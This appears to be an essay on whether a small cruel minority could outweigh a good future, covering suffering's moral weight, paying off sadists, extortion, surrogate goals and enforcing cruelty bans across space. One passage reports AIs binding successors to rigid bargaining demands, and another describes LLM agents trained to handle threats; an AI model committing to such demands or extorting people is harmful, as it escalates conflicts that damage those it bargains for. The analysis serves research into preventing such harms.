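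Knutsson (2017) thinks the question may not make sense until someone defines a unit of pleasure and a unit of pain. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which nobody could answer without a unit of each. A common proposal is to count the smallest differences a person can notice, but it is unclear what that would mean for hardware that doesn't exist yet.

Knutsson also points out that H and D leave out the resources needed to develop and build the hardware, and hardware for pain might need fewer. Someone with a whole galaxy would care little about the resources used for design, since the design is done only once, but needing more resources for every machine would matter at any scale.

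Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, compares the components of happiness and suffering. Both involve detecting a stimulus, judging it good or bad, learning from it, remembering it, and trying to prolong or escape it. Most of these steps in one have a counterpart in the other, though stress hormones and other bodily reactions may not. He concludes that happiness and suffering are fairly symmetric in principle, and that some possible mind could probably feel pleasure as intense as the pain of torture.

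However, he notes that it is hard to say where the zero point between pleasure and pain lies. For example, a simple learning program that receives rewards between 0 and 1 can have as much pleasure as pain if 0.5 counts as neutral, but only varying degrees of suffering if 1 does.

Some philosophers think human experience is like the second case. In *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, Magnus Vinding suggests that nothing may be better than a completely undisturbed state of mind, a view with roots in Epicurus. If so, and if only experiences matter, g can never be above zero and any suffering makes the total negative. In *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, Adam Shriver argues on different grounds that pleasure and pain are two types of experience that contribute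 very differently to well-being.

Shulman's guess seems a reasonable starting point for hardware that nobody has designed, but it could be wrong. If D were ten times H, dolorium with 9% of the energy would cancel out hedonium with the other 91%.

### How hard each side tries

A larger imbalance could arise if cruel people pursued suffering single-mindedly while everyone else had ordinary aims. Suppose the majority achieves 1% of the best possible value per unit of resources, sadists achieve the worst possible, and the best and worst are equally intense. Then g is 0.01, b is 1, and the break-even share is:

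0.01 / (0.01 + 1) ≈ 0.99%

In *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the *Better Futures* essays, Moorhouse and MacAskill explain how a pleasant civilization could achieve so little of the value possible. The value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as how happy people are, how free they are and how many of them there are, so a very low score on any one makes the total very low. In their toy model, each of five factors is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average future has about 3% of the maximum value. A few very good futures pull up that average, and half of all futures fall below 0.94%. A cruel share of 1% at full intensity would outweigh the good in that half.

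MacAskill's own estimate is more optimistic. In the Forethought essay on convergence, he puts the expected value of a future in which humanity survives at 5–10% of the best feasible. If every such future had exactly that value, the break-even share would be between 4.8% and 9.1%. But an expected value of 10% could also mean a one-in-ten chance of a superb future and a nine-in-ten chance of one worth almost nothing. In the second case, even a tiny cruel share could outweigh the good.

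Sadists might also create far less suffering than is possible. A sadist who wants to hear his victims beg needs minds that can speak and understand what is happening to them. A retributivist needs particular people, with memories of what they did. Neither would necessarily want dolorium, which could consist of enormous numbers of very simple minds. Knutsson stresses that maximising total pain differs from maximising its intensity, so the most efficient dolorium might even contain only mild pain, which would not satisfy a sadist.

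The table shows the break-even share for different levels of efficiency, again assuming that the best and worst are equally intense.

| | Cruel people reach 100% of the worst | 10% of the worst | 1% of the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority reaches 100% of the best | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| Majority reaches 10% of the best | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| Majority reaches 1% of the best | 1% | 9% | 50% |

A small cruel share is therefore most dangerous when cruel people are much more efficient at producing suffering than the majority is at producing happiness. The majority might be inefficient because people disagree about what is best, most of them want things other than the greatest good, and many might find hedonium pointless or repulsive. A cruel person has to satisfy only himself, but no one has shown that cruel people want to maximize total suffering any more than kind people want to maximize total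 happiness.

### How much weight to give suffering

So far, one unit of suffering has counted as much as one unit of happiness, as it does for a classical utilitarian. Many people think suffering matters more. If it counts w times as much, the break-even share falls to:

g / (g + w × b)

MacAskill estimates in draft work that someone who is unsure which moral view is right should give bads about four to ten times the weight of goods. If sadists and the benign majority are equally efficient at producing what they want, the bads would then cancel out the goods when sadists hold between 9% and 20% of resources. If the majority achieves only 1% of the best possible outcome with its share while sadists achieve the worst possible with theirs, this break-even share falls to between 0.1% and 0.25%.

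Tomasik tests how much weight suffering deserves by imagining a button that would create one mind in torment and two in bliss, with the torment and the bliss about equally intense. A classical utilitarian would press it, but Tomasik would not, and he suspects that at least half of people would agree with him. Anyone who refuses gives suffering at least twice the weight of happiness, unless they have some other reason, such as thinking it unfair to make one person suffer for two others' pleasure. Tomasik replies that the trade would be no better if a single person alternated between torture and bliss, because during the torture she would still wish she didn't exist.

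The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that it is wrong to substitute our own judgement of how bad an experience is for that of the person who has it. Tomasik answers that the person's judgement can change. Someone may accept an hour of torture for years of bliss, then give up all the bliss to make the torture stop. He sides with the person being tortured, but admits that someone in extreme pleasure might also accept any amount of later suffering to prolong the pleasure.

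On a lexical view, which Tomasik's position resembles, no amount of happiness can make up for suffering that is bad enough. He suggests drawing the line where the sufferer would no longer agree to continue for any later reward. The break-even share is then zero. This result isn't specific to cruelty, because a single unbearable accident in an otherwise perfect civilization would also make the total negative. The size of the cruel share would still matter, because a future with less unbearable suffering would still be better.

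Each side suspects the other of bias. Shulman thinks people underrate happiness because they have never experienced pleasures as intense as the worst pains. He thinks someone who had experienced both would give suffering less extra weight. Vinding answers that most people have never experienced the worst suffering either. He also cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's "existence bias", which would make living creatures want to keep living almost no matter what, and so believe that happiness can outweigh suffering. These arguments can't settle how much weight suffering deserves, because both biases could be real and nobody has measured which is stronger.

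Vinding argues more directly that if happiness can outweigh equal suffering, it could be right in theory to torture some beings for the pleasure of others. Many people find that unacceptable. A classical utilitarian can reply that nobody should do this in practice, but their view still implies that it could be right in theory. A civilization that tolerated a small cruel share because the rest was so pleasant would be close to a real example.

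### If value has a ceiling

Some people put a ceiling on value to avoid fanaticism in the decision-theoretic sense. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that the implications of such views depend heavily on the order of the arithmetic. One can subtract the bads from the goods and apply the ceiling to the result, which they call joint aggregation. Or one can limit the goods and the bads separately and then add the two results.

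They compare a future that has ten units of good and one of bad with another that has five units of good and no bad. To put numbers on their example, suppose that x units of good are worth:

v(x) = 1 − e^(−x/2)

This can never exceed 1. Suppose too that x units of bad are worth minus the same amount.

| Method | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | v(9) ≈ 0.99 | v(5) ≈ 0.92 |
| Separate | v(10) − v(1) ≈ 0.60 | v(5) ≈ 0.92 |

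Joint aggregation favours the first future. Separate aggregation favours the second, because extra good adds little once there is plenty of it, while the first unit of bad counts almost in full.

The difference is enormous at cosmic scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of stars within reach at about 10²², so a cruel share of 1% would be about 10²⁰ star systems. Suppose that one flourishing solar system already achieves half of the maximum value. With separate aggregation, a single star system full of suffering would then take away half of the maximum value, even if all the other stars were perfect.

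The total value then depends on whether badness, like goodness, has a limit. If the two limits are equal in size, a 1% cruel share is enough to reach the limit on badness. The total is then about zero, and a cruel share of 40% would make it hardly any worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill find any such limit on badness implausible, because near it almost unlimited extra suffering would be acceptable in return for a small amount of good.

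If there is no floor, and every star system full of suffering takes away as much as the first, two of them would cancel all the good that could ever exist. Even a tiny cruel share would then make the total negative, and a larger share would make it worse still.

Under joint aggregation, the total turns negative at the same cruel share as it does for a utilitarian, but abruptly. When good and bad are almost balanced across millions of galaxies, adding one good solar system could change the future from worthless to nearly perfect on this view. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "scale tipping" and consider it a serious problem for the view.

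The next table assumes that a unit of resources can do as much harm in cruel hands as it does good in benign ones.

| Moral view | When the total turns negative |
|---|---|
| Classical utilitarian | Above a 50% cruel share |
| Suffering counts ten times as much | Above 9% |
| Lexical | As soon as any suffering is unbearable |
| Ceiling, joint | Above 50%, very abruptly |
| Ceiling and equal floor, separate | Above 50%, but it is close to zero long before that |
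| Ceiling without a floor, separate | Above about two star systems |

The last three rows apply if the ceiling is on what humanity adds to the universe. If the ceiling is on the value of the whole universe, including any distant alien civilizations, humanity's contribution may cover only a tiny part of the curve. That part would be almost a straight line, so these views would work much like a utilitarian one.

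Someone unsure which view is right can't simply average the views, because they have no common scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with three views held with equal confidence: one without limits, one with a ceiling and a floor, and one with only a ceiling. They set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on all three. The worst feasible future is then −1 on the first two, but −10,000 on the third.

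Moorhouse and MacAskill then consider a gamble with a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a terrible future. If the near-best future is worth 1 and the terrible one is the worst feasible, the gamble's average value across the three views is about −333. On this scale, avoiding extreme cruelty matters far more than anything else. But another way of setting the scale, which they consider more plausible, makes the gamble much better than a safe option that would probably lead to a modest utopia.

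### Deliberate harm and indifference

Even a benign majority might cause suffering by accident. Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering divides s-risks into three kinds. Agential risks come from people who want to cause suffering, incidental risks from people pursuing other goals, and natural risks from processes that nobody controls, such as those that make wild animals suffer. The Center notes that all three mechanisms have caused enormous suffering in the past. Baumann's typology does not settle which kind will be the largest in future.

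Althaus and his co-authors expect deliberate harm to dominate as technology advances, and there is also an argument from efficiency. Let i be the suffering that the majority causes by accident per unit of resources, and let c be the suffering that cruel people cause on purpose per unit. Deliberate suffering is larger in total whenever:

s × c > (1 − s) × i

If cruel people produce 10,000 times as much suffering per unit of resources as the majority does by accident, they need only about 0.01% of all resources to cause most of the suffering. A ratio that high would be likely if they came close to making dolorium (matter arranged to produce as much suffering as possible), since accidental suffering is a by-product that nobody is trying to increase.

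The historical record so far suggests that a benign majority can cause more suffering than a cruel minority. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) counts 266 million deaths in the worst episodes of mass violence since 1800. According to the Forethought essay, farms slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year, or 266 million in about a day and a half. Even if each human victim's suffering counted a thousand times as much as a farm animal's, less than four years of slaughter would match two centuries of massacres. Most of the massacres weren't sadistic either. The paper leaves farming out of its count but calls it arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time.

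They could answer that today's farming tells us little about a civilization that can make meat without animals. But twentieth-century technology made farming crueller before it offered any alternative, because it led to factory farms, which did not exist in 1900. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that many past reforms succeeded because the victims protested, went on strike or persuaded others, which chickens can't do. Designers could also make digital minds that never complain.

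Accidental suffering might also become severe. Vinding argues that intense pain has been useful to animals because it motivates them strongly. If future minds have to compete as animals did, their makers might use extreme suffering to motivate them, without wanting anyone to suffer. The gap between c and i could then be small, and an indifferent majority with 99% of resources would cause far more suffering than a cruel 1%.

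Accidental suffering also lowers g, which is the majority's good minus the harm the majority does. If the harm exceeds the good, g is negative and the future is bad even without any cruel people. Anyone who thinks the suffering of farmed animals already outweighs human happiness must believe that g is negative today.

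## Could cruel uses be bought off, and would payment invite threats?

If a small share of resources could do so much harm when used cruelly, other people would have good reason to pay its owners to use it differently. This would be a moral trade, an exchange that at least one side makes for moral reasons. The Forethought essay on convergence gives the example of buying a caged bird to set it free.

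### The price of a harmless galaxy

Suppose a sadist owns one galaxy. Using it for cruelty is worth 1.1 to him, and filling it with monuments is worth 1. He would give up the cruelty for a tenth of another galaxy, because 1.1 galaxies of monuments are worth as much to him as one galaxy of cruelty. If his neighbours would give up to five galaxies to prevent the cruelty, any transfer between 0.1 and 5 galaxies leaves both sides better off by their own standards.

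If c is what a galaxy of cruelty is worth to him and h is what a galaxy of monuments is worth, the lowest payment he would accept for each galaxy is:

c/h − 1

| Value of cruelty relative to monuments | Lowest payment per galaxy | Would neighbours who can pay 5 get a deal? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.1 | Yes |
| 2 times | 1 | Yes |
| 4 times | 3 | Yes |
| 100 times | 99 | No |

Trade works best with people who only slightly prefer cruelty. If someone like that owned 9% of all galaxies, the others could buy him off with about 0.9% of the total. Someone who wants almost nothing except suffering would demand more than anyone could offer.

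The contract would have to forbid cruel uses of the payment as well as of the original galaxy. The two sides would also have to agree on a price. If he knows his neighbours would pay five galaxies, he may hold out for nearly that much. Each neighbour may also wait for the others to pay.

Providing a substitute for a cruel use sometimes costs less than paying someone to give it up. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a struggle between people who want to preserve wild ecosystems and people who want to end the suffering of wild animals. Each side has a 50% chance of total victory, which it values at 100, so each expects 50 from fighting. They might instead keep the species the first group cares about most and replace some animals with lifelike robots that can't suffer. If each side values this compromise at 60, both gain. A sadist might likewise settle for victims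 who only pretend to suffer, unless he cares whether their pain is real.

Trades like this are rare today. Tomasik mentions a 2008 proposal by Toby Ord that charities for and against gun control should take the part of their spending that cancels out and give it to a cause they both support. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that does this, and suggests that each side may overrate what its own money achieves.

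### Paying people to become cruel

Payment also rewards people for claiming to be cruel. Suppose 100 people own equal numbers of galaxies, one of them is cruel, and buyers pay him half a galaxy for each of his galaxies that he leaves free of cruelty. The payments total 0.5% of all galaxies. If ten others who want monuments or shrines also claim to be cruel, the payments rise to 5.5%, and each liar ends up with 50% more galaxies.

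Buyers could ask for proof that a threat of cruelty was sincere, but the most convincing proof would be to start hurting people. A reliable lie detector would catch pretenders, but not people who had made themselves cruel. In a summary of the Forethought essay, Will MacAskill warns that groups could change their own desires, or bind themselves to do things that others consider bad, to get paid. A man who wanted more monuments might have his mind altered so that he enjoyed cruelty, expecting never to act on it. If the payments stopped, he would still enjoy cruelty and would have a galaxy's resources to act on it.

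Buyers could refuse to pay people not to act on cruel wishes they acquired after the payments began. That would require good records of what people used to want, and people who expected the payments could acquire such wishes beforehand.

### Offers and threats

A sadist who accepts money to stop being cruel is different from an extortionist who plans cruelty only to get money. The table shows how their neighbours fare in each case, if the cruelty is as bad for them as losing five galaxies and they can prevent it by handing over one.

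| | They never meet him | They pay | They refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadist who would be cruel anyway | −5 | −1 | −5 |
| Extortionist who would otherwise build monuments | 0 | −1 | −5 |

The sadist is making an offer and the extortionist a threat, because neighbours who pay the sadist end up better off than if they had never met him, while the extortionist leaves them worse off whether they pay or refuse. Forethought's example of a threat is Alice, who doesn't care about animals but says she will mistreat them unless Bob, who does care, gives her resources.

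Whether a sadist is making an offer or a threat depends on what he would have done if he and his neighbours had never met. A world in which he never existed is the wrong baseline, since the neighbours would obviously prefer it. Some cases are mixed. If a sadist would have had 1,000 victims anyway but plans for a million to raise his price, he is making an offer to spare the 1,000 and a threat to harm the rest.

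Once the neighbours have met him, they face the same choice in both rows of the table, between losing one galaxy and suffering a loss of five. To tell an offer from a threat, they would have to know what he would have done if he had never heard of them, and he has a strong incentive to lie about that.

### Threats that people carry out

If victims always paid, extortionists would never have to carry out a threat. But a victim who thinks the extortionist is bluffing may refuse, and the extortionist may then carry out the threat so that people will believe him next time. Both sides can also commit themselves too early. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, describes two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before learning that the other has done the same, leaving neither successor able to back down.

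Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in the Forethought essay that carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the future's value if suffering counts for more than happiness, if it takes fewer resources to produce, or if there is a limit to how good the future can be but not to how bad. Even without those assumptions, most of the value could be lost if people spent a large fraction of all resources on carrying out threats. Threats that succeed also do damage, because decent people are less likely to make threats and could lose most of what they own to people who do.

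Nobody has estimated how common such threats would be. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied the subject deeply and that researchers are reluctant to publish on it because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

### Fanatics who will not sell

Some people would refuse any payment, because accepting it would mean giving up one of the sacred values that Katsafanas attributes to fanatics. Drawing on work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics may see any compromise on these values as betrayal.

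Offering money can make people more hostile to a deal. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) presented Israeli settlers and Palestinians with hypothetical peace deals that involved giving up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Among those who held it sacred, adding material benefits to the deal increased anger and support for violence. Opposition fell when the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

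The deals were hypothetical, and people might react differently to real ones. But the results suggest that buyers should offer a fanatic something other than galaxies. Tomasik concludes that compromise over sacred values is not hopeless, but that it requires trading more than one kind of thing. Buyers might, for instance, recognise a creed's holy places in return for an end to its punishments. This won't work if the creed demands that the buyers convert, or if both sides hold the same thing sacred and can't divide it. Jews and Muslims, for example, both revere the site in Jerusalem where the Al-Aqsa Mosque stands.

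A leader who is willing to sell may be unable to carry out the deal. Jewish and Muslim extremists have assassinated leaders on their own side for being willing to compromise over the Holy Land. Buyers may have sacred values too, and many people would find it outrageous to pay a torturer, even to spare his victims.

Buyers also have to trust the seller to keep the deal. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that people find fanatics' threats more credible than their promises. Someone who thinks you deserve to suffer has a motive to carry out a threat against you and little reason to keep a promise to you.

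Other people might refuse to trade because they prefer to gamble. Tomasik imagines someone for whom twice the resources is four times as good. Half of everything would give this person 25% of the greatest possible value, while a 50% chance of everything would give them 50% on average. This person would rather fight an equal rival than share, though Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

### Refusing to pay

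Extortion is profitable only if victims give in often enough. Suppose an extortionist gains one galaxy when a victim pays, and always spends a tenth of a galaxy on carrying out the threat when she refuses. If q is the chance that she pays, he profits on average whenever:

q × 1 > (1 − q) × 0.1

A threatener gains from making threats if victims give in more than about 9% of the time. If they refuse 95% of the time, he loses by making threats and has no reason to make any, but if they refuse 90% of the time, he still gains slightly and carries out nine threats in ten. Refusing nearly always can therefore lead to far more suffering than either refusing always or giving in.

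Refusing to pay doesn't deter a sadist who enjoys carrying out his threats. A buyer who refuses both offers and threats because she can't tell them apart would also abandon victims whom a small payment could have saved. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, adds that extortionists might punish people for committing never to pay, to discourage others from doing the same.

### Banning threats

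A law could forbid threats while still allowing people to buy off genuine sadists. But to tell the two apart, a court would have to decide what someone would have done if he had never met his neighbours, which is as hard for a judge as it is for the neighbours.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. People who profit from threats would likely want compensation for accepting the ban, and paying them would reward them for being dangerous. The ban would also have to work inside distant territories that their owners control.

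### Redirecting threats

Another proposal aims to make threats harmless instead of preventing them. Caspar Oesterheld suggested it in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann later named it a "surrogate goal".

In Baumann's example, Alice cares about staying alive, and Bob could threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She therefore makes herself care just as much about preventing something meaningless, such as a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses and he makes it, Alice is still alive. People can't easily change their goals like this, but they might build such a goal into an AI that bargains for them.

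A surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion, since Alice is as likely to pay as before. This is deliberate, so that Bob loses nothing when she adopts the goal and has no reason to punish her for it.

Bob must believe that Alice really cares about spheres. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people usually judge what others want by what they do. If Alice never uses resources to prevent spheres, Bob may not believe her, but any resources she does use this way are wasted. Bob may also know something she doesn't, for example that killing her would take fewer resources than making the sphere. She could allow for this by making spheres a more attractive target, but she would then lose more to extortion.

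*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. In its 101 scenarios, someone threatens a model's user, for example by saying they will spend $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business. In a matching version, the person threatens to burn the $100 instead. The aim was for the model to give in equally often to both threats.

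Simply telling the model to do this worked poorly. Further training and a three-step method both worked much better. In the three-step method, the model detects a threat to burn money, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and answers the rewritten version without seeing the original. This method also had the fewest side effects. But the models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are old, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone making threats would choose the harmless kind.

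Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, an agreement that leaves everyone at least as well off however they would have bargained without it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken, a game in which two players each choose to dare or swerve:

| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
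|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so both players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, but neither can end up worse off. If both dare, a lottery gives them a 5 in 12 chance of the original disaster, and otherwise they both swerve. The other improvements come from an extra option that gives one player 8 and the other nothing. The player with 8 then gives part of it to the other.

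The agreement works only if both players can bind themselves to it. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists other open problems: people may demand more once they know a breakdown will do less damage, they may disagree about which agreement to adopt, and an earlier commitment may prevent them from adopting any.

These methods are much more promising against extortionists than against sadists. An extortionist who only wants resources doesn't care whether he threatens people or platinum, but a sadist would rather hurt people. If a sadist's gain always exactly equals his victims' loss, no agreement can make both sides better off.

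## Could bans on cruelty be enforced inside distant or sovereign holdings?

Some sadists and fanatics would refuse any payment to stop, so other people could protect their victims only by banning the cruelty and enforcing the ban. The owner of a galaxy would object that what happens there is his own business. Governments have long said the same about their territory, and outsiders have occasionally overruled them.

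### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

The most expensive attempt to enforce such a ban abroad began after Britain abolished its own slave trade in 1807. British ships had been carrying about half of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic, and Britain now tried to stop other countries' trade too. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that the effort cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year for 60 years, and that about 5,000 of its people died, most of them from disease.

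Britain spent only about 0.05% of its national income a year on patrols, courts and diplomacy. Most of the rest of the cost was business it gave up while its rivals carried on. People who gain nothing from cruelty would lose no such business, so they would pay only for the policing.

Britain's naval patrols against the slave trade achieved little for decades. Most slave-trading countries agreed in principle to stop, but few let British warships search their vessels, and slavers switched to whichever flag still protected them, often the American one. Slavers shipped about 2.1 million people between 1811 and 1850. At their peak, the patrols used more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), but they freed only about 150,000 people over the whole campaign.

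Britain's breakthrough against the slave trade came when it used force against Brazil, a weaker country. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and within months Brazil began to enforce its own ban on importing slaves. Britain was more careful with the United States, and backed down in 1841 and 1858 when the Americans objected to searches of their ships.

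Even this success was mostly limited to the sea. Slavery itself continued in Brazil until 1888. In Cuba, British officials tried to find and free people whom slavers had landed illegally, but after a slave revolt in 1844 a new law forbade searches of plantations.

Kaufmann and Pape think Britain kept up its campaign against the slave trade mainly because of domestic politics. The core of the antislavery movement was Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw the trade as one of their own country's sins. After 1832 they made up about a fifth of the electorate, which was larger than the usual gap between the two main parties, so neither party could risk losing their support. Kaufmann and Pape think few societies would ever sacrifice so much purely for the sake of foreigners.

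Historians disagree about whether to treat the campaign as a model. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) credits it with one of the first treaty systems to enforce a humanitarian rule by military means. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes that liberals should use force sparingly.

### Governments, torturers and farmers

In 2005 the members of the United Nations accepted a "responsibility to protect" people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If a government clearly fails to protect its own population, other countries may use force, but only with the Security Council's approval. The Council approved force in Libya in March 2011. NATO's bombing helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and the country later fell into civil war. Russia and China, which had abstained from the vote, said NATO had gone beyond its mandate. That October they vetoed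 a resolution condemning the Syrian government, whose war against its opponents went on to kill hundreds of thousands of people.

Diplomacy worked better in Kenya, where more than 1,000 people died in violence after the election of December 2007. Within about two months, Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general, persuaded the rival leaders to share power. Both needed foreign support, so outsiders had some influence without sending troops.

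Courts have convicted individual torturers for crimes committed in other countries. The UN Convention against Torture, adopted in 1984, obliges its members to prosecute or extradite suspected torturers they find on their territory, wherever the torture took place. British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet in London in 1998, but the government sent him home in 2000 because of his health. A special court in Senegal convicted Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, in 2016. In 2022 a German court convicted Anwar Raslan, who had run interrogations at a Syrian prison.

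All three men had lost or given up power and left the country where the torture took place. In 2002 the International Court of Justice held that even a serving foreign minister is immune from prosecution in other countries' courts. A ruler who stays in the same country as his victims therefore has little to fear from such trials.

Trade rules can influence what happens in other countries without anyone having to enter them. The European Union banned most seal products in 2009 because of the cruelty of seal hunts, and Canada and Norway complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2014 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that the EU could ban the products to protect public morals, but found that an exception for Inuit hunts favoured Greenland over Canada. The EU rewrote the exception and kept the ban. Canadian hunters killed about 218,000 harp seals in 2008 and fewer than 80,000 in 2009,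 though fur prices had also collapsed.

California bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in pens too small to turn around in, even if the farm is in another state. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected the industry's challenge to the ban. California buys about 13% of the country's pork and produces almost none, so many farmers elsewhere had a reason to comply.

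In each of these cases, outsiders had something the offender needed, or could seize him or his ships. A self-sufficient owner of a distant galaxy would have nothing to sell and no reason to travel.

### News that arrives too late

Distance also delays any rescue. If cruelty begins d light years away, the news takes d years to arrive. If rescuers then travel at a fraction v of the speed of light, the victims must wait at least:

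d + d/v years

| Where the victims are | Distance in light years | Shortest wait at 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest star | 4.25 | 8.5 years |
| Across the Milky Way | 50,000 | About 100,000 years |
| Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million | About 5 million years |

Eight billion victims in Andromeda would suffer for a combined 40 quadrillion years before anyone could reach them. News from the most distant galaxies that probes can reach would never get home, because the universe is expanding.

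Punishment might still deter an owner who expected to live for millions of years, though the owner would also have that long to prepare for it.

### The cost of breaking in

Rescuers might also be unable to win. Military theorists call a situation defence-dominant when holding territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* notes that past periods of defence dominance, such as the age of castles, ended when someone invented a better way to attack. In space, defence dominance might last indefinitely, because technology would eventually stop advancing. The first owner of a star system could then keep it for as long as they liked.

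There are physical reasons to expect defenders to have the advantage between galaxies. By the time a beam fired at Andromeda arrived, the attackers' information about the target's position would be five million years old, and the defenders could keep moving anything they valued. Missiles can steer, but they travel slower than light, and a small push is enough to make one miss. An invasion fleet would have to brake, which would reveal its position.

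Suppose a cruel owner holds 1% of all resources and spends a tenth of that on defence, and that attackers must spend 100 times as much as the defender. Conquering him would cost:

0.01 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.1

That would mean spending 10% of all resources to free 1%. This would make no sense in a war for territory, but a war to stop cruelty could still be worthwhile if the defender did more than about ten times as much harm per galaxy as other people did good. If the attackers had to spend 1,000 times as much as the defender, the war would use up everything anyone owned.

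Nobody knows the real ratio, and it may be lower near Earth. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that today's military technology gives attackers in space the advantage. Large fixed structures, such as mirrors around a star, would also be easy to hit. Enforcing a ban by force is therefore most plausible early on, while the owner is still nearby and has had little time to build.

### Why powerful neighbours might stay out

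*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives several reasons why neighbours might not intervene even if they could win. Many people favour isolation on principle or to avoid trouble, and isolationism has often been popular in the United States. Others see interference in another society as colonialism, especially if the cruelty is part of a religion or culture, and some keep quiet for fear of seeming bigoted. The norm of national sovereignty, which usually does good by preventing wars, also discourages intervention.

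Neighbours may also care more about autonomy than about suffering far away, as most people do when they leave wild animals to suffer. If the victims are digital minds, neighbours may doubt that they can suffer at all. A government may even support a cruel regime because the two share an enemy.

Althaus and his co-authors point out that the more a rescue demands of people, the more they must care to attempt it. They also doubt that the victims could free themselves, because advanced AI would make it easier for a regime to watch its subjects and crush a revolt.

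These reasons come from a world in which intervention kills soldiers and uses money that voters want for other things. A very rich civilization could send machines instead, using resources it hardly needed. That would reduce the sacrifice, but respect for sovereignty and doubts about digital minds would remain.

Cambodia shows how strong respect for sovereignty can be. Vietnam invaded in December 1978 after repeated Khmer Rouge attacks on its territory, and ended a regime that had killed well over a million people. Most UN members condemned the invasion, and for years they let the overthrown government keep Cambodia's seat.

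### Conditions on the claim

It would be easier to set conditions before settlers leave, when they have a reason to accept limits because they still need a launcher, a licence or their neighbours' consent. They would no longer need any of these after settling a galaxy. *How to make the future better* suggests delaying widespread settlement, which would leave more time to agree on the conditions.

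One possible condition for digital minds is a limit on how much computing power an owner could build. Some of Britain's treaties similarly targeted equipment. They let courts condemn a ship that was obviously equipped for slaving, so patrols did not have to catch it with slaves on board.

The limit would have to be extremely low. At 20 watts per mind, a computer using a millionth of the Sun's output could still run about two billion times as many minds as there are people alive today. A limit strict enough to prevent cruelty on that scale would also rule out nearly all good uses of digital minds.

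Inspection rights are less restrictive. Inspectors could not judge a computer from outside, because it gives off heat whether it is running a torture chamber or a weather forecast. They would have to look at the programs. Suppose each of an owner's machines can run one mind, and he has hidden V victims among them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, inspectors would have to check a random share of the machines equal to about:

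3/V

| Hidden victims | Share of machines to check |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 8 billion | Less than a billionth |

(For very small numbers of victims the formula is too high, so the first row uses an exact calculation.)

Inspection is best at finding the crimes with the most victims, whatever the size of the holding. But a tiny share of a star's computers is still a huge number of machines, so even a very large crime could be hard to find. Finding eight billion victims around a star like the Sun would take about seven quadrillion checks, and even one false alarm per billion checks would produce seven million false alarms.

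The calculation also depends on inspectors knowing about all the machines and choosing which ones to check. An owner could keep some secret, move his victims before a visit, or encrypt his programs and demand privacy. Interviews may not help either. Forethought expects that a future dictator could have subjects designed to support him, and they would tell inspectors that all was well.

Inspections also require someone willing to demand them. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, can demand a short-notice inspection of another member, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

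### A guard that travels with the settlers

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes attaching conditions to each launch. One condition could be to carry an enforcer on board, so that nobody has to wait for help from home.

Before anyone launches, the parties agree on a short list of forbidden acts, such as creating minds in order to torture them. They jointly build an AI guard to enforce the list. They examine its code and training, and each party keeps a copy. Every licensed probe carries the guard. When the probe lands, the guard builds its own sensors and defences before it hands over any machines to the owner. The owner can then use the galaxy as he likes, but his larger computers will run a program only after the guard has checked it, and the guard has no power except to stop programs.

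Defence dominance would then help protect the victims, because the guard would already hold the territory and the owner would have to attack.

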